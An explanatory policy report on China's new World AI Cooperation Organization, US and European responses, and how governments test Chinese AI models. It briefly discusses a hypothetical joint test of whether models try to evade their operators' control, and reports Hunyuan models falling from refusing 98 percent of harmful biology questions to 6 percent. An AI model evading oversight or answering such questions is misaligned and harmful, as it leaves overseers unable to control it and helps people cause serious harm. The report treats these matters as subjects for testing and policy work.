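China's own international AI body needs only the countries willing to join it, whereas a limit on training runs would need both the United States and China. On 16 July 2026, 29 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and nine more signed within about a month. By early December, WAICO had a founding treaty and a host city but, as far as outsiders can tell, had not started work.

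### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, state media named Shanghai as the tentative seat and gave three broad goals: cooperating on innovation, helping poorer countries catch up, and coordinating governance. A vice foreign minister invited other countries to help design the organisation, but nobody published a timetable.

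Xi Jinping repeated the proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. Preparations were speeding up by June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* notes that no country had formally announced it would join until 29 signed at once, and infers that a good deal of diplomacy happened in private. That seems right, but it also means outsiders can't tell which governments other than China's, if any, shaped the text.

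The founders include ten African states, among them South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya, and twelve Asian ones, among them Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan. Brazil, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia also signed. No member of the G7 or the European Union did, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August the total had reached 38, about a fifth of the UN's membership (Stanciuc, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026).

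Caixin Global (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) writes that the agreement gives it only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat. The Council can also admit observers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards.

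Press accounts don't include the Council's voting rule, which largely determines how much power each member has. With one vote each and a simple majority, any 20 of the 38 members could outvote China. Under consensus, any member could block a decision, including China and small states such as Dominica.

Signing usually commits a government only to seek approval at home. China was the first of the 38 to ratify the agreement, which its legislature did on 6 November in a one-sentence decision released by Xinhua. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

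| Element | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Founding agreement | 38 signatures; approved at home by China and Russia, perhaps by others |
| Legal force | Reported for 26 November, but unclear |
| Seat | Shanghai |
| Council and Secretariat | Exist on paper; no reported meeting or head |
| Budget and contributions | Apparently unpublished |
| Common standards, interoperability, open-source support | Listed as tasks; no reported results |
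| Training places, cooperation centres, weather warnings | Promised by China over the coming years |

### What Beijing offers and what it gains

Xi addressed the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July, the day after the signing. He said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo performance, urged countries to embrace open-source AI, and called for shared rules and technical standards. He also warned countries against stretching the concept of national security too far, a warning aimed mainly at American chip controls.

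His most specific promises were 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN. China will also deploy its Mazu weather-prediction system in thirty countries over five years.

The offer of 1,000 training places a year is fairly small. It works out to seven or eight for each of the 134 countries in the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and some may be in seminars lasting only a few days. Still, eight well-chosen officials could make a real difference to a small ministry where nobody understands the technology.

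China made these promises, not WAICO, and a country may not have to join WAICO to benefit. India hasn't signed the agreement, but Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* lists it, as a member of BRICS, among the countries that the cooperation centres would serve.

Open models don't require membership either, but they can be hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a version compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a government would need at least 18 of them just to load the model. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $540,000. Most governments would do better with a smaller model or a rented service. Infrastructure is therefore the scarcest thing Beijing could offer, but China is itself short of advanced chips.

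A downloaded model has one advantage over an American service, since nobody can withdraw it. Financial Express reports that the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. That gave other countries a good reason to keep an alternative. Chinese supply is not guaranteed either, because Beijing may restrict exports of its future models.

Unlike the rest of what WAICO offers, a say in rule-making requires membership. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. AI Central cites a June 2026 study that compared WAICO with fifteen existing AI bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones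 put development at the centre of its agenda. A health ministry that wants a chatbot in Swahili could reasonably feel that those bodies offer it little.

Beijing gains potential customers, partners who share its dislike of chip controls, and a chance to spread its standards. For example, if members adopted a test modelled on China's chatbot rules, Chinese companies would already know how to pass it, though nobody has reported such a plan.

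WAICO may not need formal rules to gain influence. One contributor to a discussion by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, thinks it may be a mistake to start by treating WAICO as a norm-setting body. The Business Times likewise argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without formal authority. This is plausible because a ministry that has trained its staff on Chinese models and built its services around them will find it expensive to switch, whatever the Council decides.

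### A UN-centred policy with a body outside the UN

WAICO grew out of a policy that began with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. The initiative called for respect for each country's sovereignty and a greater voice for developing countries, and it opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. It also supported discussing a new international AI institution within the UN framework.

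In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. China and Zambia also set up a group at UN headquarters to promote this work. The initiative and the resolution required little from China and won it goodwill, since hardly any government opposes training and better access.

The Action Plan for Global Governance of AI, published on the day Li proposed WAICO, went into more detail. Concordia AI counts 13 proposals, including mutual recognition of safety tests between countries, a system for sharing information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. The plan gave preference to existing standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, and urged the UN to launch its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance quickly. But it appeared in the conference's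 name instead of the central government's, and it named nobody to carry it out.

WAICO could become the body that carries it out. But RCC's summary of WAICO's functions omits the mutual recognition of tests and the sharing of threat information, which would probably be the most useful parts for safety. The full agreement may cover them in more general wording. Chinese officials have recently emphasised practical partnerships and capacity in the developing world, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

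China's official line is that WAICO supports the UN. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that under the agreement WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and that Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. His presence gave WAICO some standing but did not make it part of the UN. A separate organisation lets Beijing choose the host city and the first members, and work without American objections, which is more control than it could ever have had over a UN agency.

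Magliveras thinks WAICO and the UN's work on AI could become closely linked. WAICO could adopt binding principles without negotiating a new treaty, and the UN might then find it hard to exclude WAICO from the Global Dialogue. He also suggests that WAICO's work could become a basis for a legal instrument if the UN ever asked its scientific panel to draft one. Such a request is unlikely, because the panel's mandate is to assess evidence without prescribing policy.

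Stanciuc describes a position paper on "digital sovereignty", dated 23 July 2026, in which Beijing gave the UN a fuller statement of its doctrine. Digital sovereignty is the idea that each country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology. Many governments like this idea because they are tired of conditions imposed from outside. It also protects China's censorship from foreign criticism, so a government can find it attractive for good or bad reasons.

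### Washington's refusal

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he accepted that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

His administration has held this view since at least 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published three days before Li's speech, it told officials to export American chips, models and standards to allies, and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. That September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

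WAICO has no such control. It can't bind a country that hasn't joined, and it has adopted no known rules that would bind its members. An American company would be affected only if members such as Brazil or Indonesia wrote WAICO standards into their own laws, which the company would then have to meet to sell there.

The US government seems more worried about losing partners. It leads Pax Silica, a group that works on trusted supply chains for minerals, semiconductors and AI infrastructure. In August, Stanciuc reported that American officials were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. It is unclear whether they sent it. Sending it would be hard to reconcile with Trump's objection to outside control, since it would limit those countries' choices more than anything WAICO has done.

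### Join, observe or work elsewhere

Russia has chosen to join. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that AI would become another area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. According to Klerk.ru, Russia also promotes its approach through the UN dialogue, BRICS and other groups. Western sanctions leave Russia with few other sources of advanced technology, so its decision is a poor guide for a country that can still deal with both China and the West.

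Brazil is closer to that position. It sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, to sign (Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026)). Her job suggests an interest in using AI in government, though the choice of signatory is weak evidence.

India stayed out, and its government does not seem to have explained why. An opinion article, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests that the reasons were security concerns and India's other alignments, and warns that India could lose influence because many other BRICS members have joined. India had joined Pax Silica that February. It is a founding member of the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), so it evidently doesn't refuse to join China-led bodies on principle.

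The main argument for joining now is that the first Council will probably decide how the organisation works, whom it hires and which standards it takes up first. A few active members could have a lot of influence over a new and possibly small secretariat. But the treaty text is already fixed, and countries that signed later have lost little so far, since the Chinese foreign ministry counts all 38 signatories as founding members, including the nine later ones (La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*).

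Opponents say that early members lend legitimacy to an organisation whose values they may not share. A CEIAS contributor makes this case about Serbia, calling it a European state that is helping to normalise Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance. The argument is strongest for democracies whose reputation would add to the organisation's legitimacy, since one more small state would change little. Germany's signature would matter a good deal to Beijing, so Germany could ask for more before signing than after.

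Observer status would let a government see the agenda without endorsing it. This is attractive if observers get the documents and may speak, but the rules for observers don't seem to be public.

The three alternatives serve different purposes. The UN's scientific panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, so governments get their assessment of the evidence but can't direct it. Every UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue. The network of AI safety institutes is the best place to learn how to test a frontier model, but it has only ten members and is most useful to countries with their own technical staff. None of the three will train many officials or supply computers.

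Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of institutes, so countries can join both unless Washington forces them to choose. It could do so through export controls. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil all signed the Shanghai agreement, and the November rule on chip rentals covers exports to all three. Nobody has shown that WAICO membership influenced the rule's coverage, but governments in that position have to consider how membership might affect their next licence application.

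For a middle-sized country that depends on American chips and doesn't urgently need Chinese help, observing is probably the best choice for now. It could use Chinese open models without joining and assign its few specialists to the UN dialogue or joint testing. A poorer country with little access to American technology has a better case for joining, provided it first finds out what it must pay, how the Council votes and how it can leave.

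### What the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank can tell

Supporters of early membership can point to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in January 2016. The Obama administration discouraged allies from joining, but Britain announced in March 2015 that it would, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. They joined before governments had signed the bank's founding articles, so they had a say in the text. The bank later adopted environmental and social standards similar to the World Bank's, and financed many of its early projects jointly with established lenders.

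Even with the other members, China can block the bank's most important decisions alone, because they need 75 percent of the votes and China holds about 26 percent. Canada's government halted its work with the bank in 2023, after the bank's Canadian communications chief resigned and accused the Communist Party of dominating the bank. The bank denied the accusation.

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the AIIB suspended its business with Russia and Belarus, although Beijing's diplomacy gave little reason to expect this. The bank borrows on international markets and needs a high credit rating, so it had to reassure Western investors and shareholders.

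WAICO has no comparable reason to please the West. As far as anyone knows, it has no capital to protect and no bonds to sell, and no large Western economy is a member. Large developing countries, such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, are therefore the most likely to change it from within. They could begin by asking the first Council to publish its voting rules and budget, and by proposing an early project based on one of the 2025 plan's safety ideas, such as mutually recognised tests.

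## Preparing government agencies outside China

Whether or not a government joins WAICO, its officials have to judge Chinese models, proposals and promises. Asia Society's 2026 roadmap for the US–China dialogue argues that neither Washington nor Beijing is well prepared for this kind of work, because of what it calls an "expertise-authority gap". Officials with the power to make decisions usually can't test a frontier model, and their colleagues who know how have little power. This gap would be a problem even without mistrust, because two presidents could sincerely agree to cooperate and then find that no agency in either country was equipped to do the work.

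### Who can test and who can decide

Among US government agencies, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate theirs, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI can't stop a release. The Department of Energy also has expertise, but less of it. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

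Other agencies have more authority. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles offensive and defensive cyber work, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian networks. The Treasury leads the talks with Beijing, the State Department covers arms control, and the Commerce Department controls exports. Few of their staff have spent much time studying why AI models behave as they do.

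The Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models after only 18 days, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Asia Society attributes the controls to a fear that foreign adversaries would jailbreak the models. The controls may have been a sensible precaution, but they suggest that the department had the authority to block models before it had a settled process for judging them.

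CAISI's own position has weakened. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters hope this change will bring more influence and money, while critics fear politics will affect the centre's findings.

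China has a similar gap, since the officials best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power. Its testers also seem to work less closely with developers than CAISI does, and they appear to lack a way to test models with the security services under classified conditions.

### What the June order changed

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a scaled-back version of the order he had refused to sign in May. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns about the earlier draft.

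*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out any licensing requirement. It doesn't mention China or CAISI, and the lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through CAISI's parent body.

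The order therefore improved matters by giving one official clear authority over one question, but that question is only about hacking. The risks of biological weapons and loss of control don't affect whether a model is covered, although CAISI and the Energy Department know a good deal about testing for them.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the process works. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. Officials have a good reason to keep the thresholds secret, since publishing them could reveal what the NSA can do, but that reason doesn't obviously apply to the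 whole framework.

In October Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names the force's leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The force could close the gap if Clayton can settle disputes between agencies and relies on CAISI for technical advice, but otherwise it will be another office to consult.

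### Answering a technical proposal from Beijing

Suppose Chinese negotiators propose a joint test of whether models try to evade their operators' control, and ask for access to a closed American model without its safety filters. Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, but Asia Society warns that officials in Washington can easily read such a request as an attempt to obtain American technology.

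The proposal would go first to Bessent, who has only a small staff for AI. CAISI could probably tell him within days whether the test was sound and how much access it really needed, but it couldn't offer that access because the model belongs to a company. The NSA would want to know what Chinese testers might learn about the model's hacking abilities, but couldn't tell them what result would worry it because its threshold is classified. Commerce would have to decide whether access counted as an export. The State Department would have its own view of how the offer fitted with other talks. Any of these agencies could delay the reply for months, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

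A better reply would be to propose running the test on open-weight models that both countries already have. CAISI's staff could draft that counteroffer in an afternoon but have no authority to send it. The simplest remedy, which would cost almost nothing, is to name one official who can set a deadline and send the answer, and to require that official to consult CAISI first.

Asia Society expects a fuller arrangement to take at least one to two years. Expert bodies would exchange test methods, supervised by diplomats and security officials. It thinks biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, since neither government wants third parties to acquire such weapons. Cyber risks are more sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure.

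The roadmap also blames the expertise-authority gap for the end of the Geneva channel. This probably overstates the gap's role, because better staffing wouldn't have made the incoming Trump administration more interested in the talks.

### Measuring abilities instead of the gap

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), contains the most detailed American plan for dealing with Chinese models. Remler, who used to lead AI policy in a State Department office, argues that governments should measure the absolute capabilities of Chinese systems instead of focusing on how far they trail American ones.

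In a hypothetical example, a model needs 60 points to carry out a complete cyberattack on its own. One year the best Chinese model scores 50 and the best American model 80. The next year they score 65 and 110. A policymaker who tracked only the American lead, which grew from 30 points to 45, would think things had improved, even though Chinese hackers could now use a model to carry out a complete attack.

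The argument is persuasive for attacks and surveillance. Relative measures are still useful for defence, because the gap shows roughly how long defenders have with a new ability before anyone can download it. Agencies should publish both kinds of measure.

Remler sorts the risks by what an AI system affects and by how the danger arises.

| Area | Direct use by the Chinese state | Spread of Chinese models abroad |
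|---|---|---|
| Kinetic (physical force) | Military planning and cyberattacks | Criminals and hostile states use open models with weak safeguards |
| Cognitive (beliefs and information) | Surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Party views and security flaws enter foreign software |
| Economic and technological | Stronger Chinese industry | Foreign users become dependent, which gives Beijing leverage |

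The evidence for these categories varies in strength. The best evidence of direct state use is leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm with military and intelligence clients. They describe a system powered by DeepSeek that built psychological profiles and ran influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Procurement records show that Chinese military bodies buy systems from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that at least some have begun to use them for intelligence work. Remler accepts that the models are not ready to be used in weapons.

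DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on text questions about virology laboratory problems, against an average of 22.6 percent for human virologists. This shows that the model has useful knowledge, but not that a novice could make a pathogen with its help. More worryingly, successive releases of Tencent's Hunyuan models went from refusing 98 percent of a set of harmful biology questions to refusing 6 percent. Refusal rates rose again after public benchmarks exposed the problem, which suggests that developers added safeguards to each model separately and that later releases could lose them again.

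The study's claim that alignment with the party deepens with every new model goes beyond its evidence, which comes largely from two versions of DeepSeek-R1. A later Alibaba model repeated fewer party narratives than the second of them. The share of tasks that leading Chinese models solve in a programming benchmark is given as about half in one place, but the same scores are described as "roughly three-quarters" in another. The summary lists Baidu among the seven leading developers, while the main text lists ByteDance instead. These mistakes don't undermine the argument for measuring abilities, but they show why someone outside the security agencies should check such assessments.

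### Six recommendations

Remler mostly recommends gathering more information. He also wants tougher measures, such as tighter export controls, but says officials can't design them well without better information. The table compares each recommendation with the nearest existing effort.

| Recommendation | Cost given | Nearest existing effort |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce publishes a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release | $10–20 million a year | CAISI's tests, now unpublished |
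| CISA issues alerts about Chinese models and sets up a centre where developers share threat information | $10–15 million to start | A clearinghouse for software flaws under the June order |
| Commerce writes testing guidelines for American companies that host Chinese models | – | Microsoft says it tested DeepSeek-R1 before offering it |
| The Energy Department tests Chinese models in classified laboratories | Uses existing computers | Its classified tests of Anthropic's models |
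| The State Department meets nine partners every month | – | The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 |
| Commerce reports on China's AI industry twice a year | – | A House bill of November 2025 for annual reports |

None of the efforts in the last column amounts to adopting the recommendation. The clearinghouse comes closest, but the June order set it up to find and repair software flaws from any source, and it doesn't, for example, warn a hospital that the model behind its AI assistant is easy to hijack.

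The monthly meetings would bring together Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Israel, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan. Participants would agree on a common test, coordinate the release of results, and prepare joint action against Chinese developers. Remler would dissolve the group if it had achieved nothing measurable within a year. His list leaves out France, where Mistral is based, and the EU institutions that enforce Europe's AI law, which would make joint action in Europe harder.

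He also complained in June that UK AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. Within a month, the institute published its work on three Chinese models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3.

### Is 72 hours feasible?

Published evaluations have usually taken far longer than three days.

| Model | Release | CAISI's report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 days |
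| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | July 2026 | 15 to 45 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | July 2026 (with UK AISI) | About a week |

These delays don't show how long the tests took, because the Commerce Department reportedly held back finished results on the original DeepSeek-R1. The Kimi K3 report was quick partly because it covered only a few cyber tests.

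Three days should be enough for a short set of automated tests if CAISI has prepared them in advance and the weights are available. Remler's minimum set covers hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship, all of which CAISI has tested before. Three days isn't enough for a report like the one on GLM-5.2, where CAISI also had to rule out setup errors and search for attacks tailored to the model. A reasonable compromise would be for CAISI to publish a preliminary note after 72 hours that clearly states its uncertainty, and a full report within about a month. The note should include only results that the testers have reproduced, because an early mistake could spread widely before CAISI corrected it.

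The work also comes in bursts. In February 2026, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba released new models on the 11th, 14th and 16th, so the assessment deadlines for the last two would have overlapped. If each of seven developers made three major releases a year, CAISI would have to assess 21 models, and Remler's budget would allow about $0.5 million to $1 million for each. The China work alone would at least double CAISI's entire budget if that budget is $10 million, as the Associated Press reported. Delo put it at $15 million.

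Money and time are no longer the main obstacles, however. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new order. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports still appeared in July, so the pause may have started late or allowed exceptions. By August Congress was asking why publication had stopped. Remler proposes a directive from the commerce secretary that would make the deadline binding. The directive should also require publication of results on a fixed date unless a named official objects in writing, because the delay with DeepSeek-R1 came after testing ended.

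### European advice and European restrictions

*China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025), a study for the LeidenAsiaCentre, gives European officials quite different advice. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe China's AI policy as "prudent but accommodative", with growth as the priority and narrow rules for particular risks. They also find that ministries, regional governments, companies and universities often want different things. They think an AI security committee under the CAC, which brings together 58 organisations, is one of the bodies that deserve closer attention.

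They recommend working with China on shared interests, including bias, transparency and technical standards, and holding research exchanges based on open-source models. For military AI, they want crisis communication and a strategic dialogue about nuclear command systems. Governments should also consider how their own actions add to China's sense of threat, and study what countries in the Global South want rather than treat them as a prize for one side or the other.

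This advice is sensible, but its conclusions include little about who should do the work or what it would cost. It also depends on officials having a good deal of expertise, because they can't take advantage of a disagreement between two Chinese ministries unless they can follow it.

Some European governments have funded programmes that build general knowledge of China. Britain said in 2023 that it would double funding for a government-wide programme that includes Mandarin training. The Dutch foreign ministry supports a China Knowledge Network that connects officials with researchers. Such programmes help officials read a CAC notice but don't necessarily help them judge a benchmark. The European Commission's AI Office needs both skills, because the EU's AI Act covers Chinese developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe.

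Restrictions in Europe came faster than expertise, and the best-known ones concern DeepSeek:

- In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it.
- That June Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores, because it sent personal data to China unlawfully.
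- In July 2025 the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state administration, on the ground that Chinese law could force the company to hand over data.

Britain was more relaxed at first. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in January 2025 that people would have to make their own choices about DeepSeek while officials studied it.

The grounds for these restrictions apply mainly to DeepSeek's own service. If a ministry runs the open weights on its own computers, its data need not go to China, and the Czech warning reportedly didn't rule this out. Remler replies that a local copy may still repeat party narratives and follow malicious instructions. He is right, but those are reasons to test the model for a particular job, while the transfer of data to China is a reason to keep confidential information off the service entirely.

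### What to pay for first

A government with a limited budget has four main choices. The costs without a source here are rough assumptions.

| Investment | Cost | Speed | If relations worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists in Chinese and AI | About $2 million a year | Months to hire, two years or more to train | More useful, because official contacts shrink |
| Standing capacity to test models | $10–20 million a year on Remler's estimate | Months with existing staff, longer from nothing | Useful while Chinese companies publish weights |
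| Cyber defence | Easily over $100 million | Some repairs within weeks, most take years | Very useful |
| Procurement rules | A few staff, plus switching costs | Months | Useful if the rules are narrow |

Cyber defence should usually come first, even though it costs the most. Nobody can withdraw a model that a criminal has downloaded, and better defences also protect against American AI agents that act in unintended ways. The June order calls for CISA to make tools available to organisations with few security staff, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Helping 2,000 hospitals would cost $100 million, assuming $50,000 each.

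The specialists are the best value for money. The US State Department's language school allows about 88 weeks of full-time classes for Mandarin, so a government that waits for a crisis to start training them will be too late. Governments can save time by pairing people who already read Chinese with engineers, instead of searching for people with both skills.

Most countries don't need a full testing centre. UK AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, so a small country would do better to place two or three engineers with an existing institute and contribute tests in its own language.

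Governments could introduce procurement rules now at little cost, beginning with a requirement that suppliers name the model inside their product. The American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf included Zhipu models, and users noticed only when Chinese characters appeared in their code. Rules should also depend on the task, since a locally run Qwen model that sorts public comments needs much less scrutiny than an agent with access to a tax database. Agencies should stay able to switch suppliers, whatever the country of origin, because American models can also become unavailable, as the controls of June 2026 showed.

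### Does a security framing exaggerate party control?

Remler writes that in China's system "any company can function as an instrument of state power". He points to the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and to rules that require companies to report software flaws to the state before publishing them. Critics say this view confuses what the party could order with what it does day to day. Qiao-Franco and van Beek's account of competing interests supports the critics, as does companies' lobbying to soften the generative AI rules.

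Both views are useful, but for different decisions. A ministry choosing where to store secrets should plan for what Beijing could legally demand, because it can't undo a leak. A negotiator predicting what DeepSeek or the CAC will do next needs to know how each behaves in practice, and would often be wrong to treat them as a single actor.

The framing can also discourage contact. Remler calls advocates of cooperation with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the party treats AI safety. An ambitious official who reads that may decide that a technical meeting with Shanghai AI Laboratory would hurt their career. Asia Society finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. The framing may be one reason, but legal restrictions and leadership changes at CAISI would also make its staff cautious.

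None of the six recommendations requires less contact, and better testing would give American officials more to discuss. Agencies could limit the harm by separating three kinds of claim in every assessment: what the model did in a test, who could gain access to its data, and what the Chinese government seems to intend. A Chinese expert who rejects the third can still check the first by running the same weights. Agencies could also give staff a short written list of topics they may discuss with Chinese counterparts without asking permission each time.
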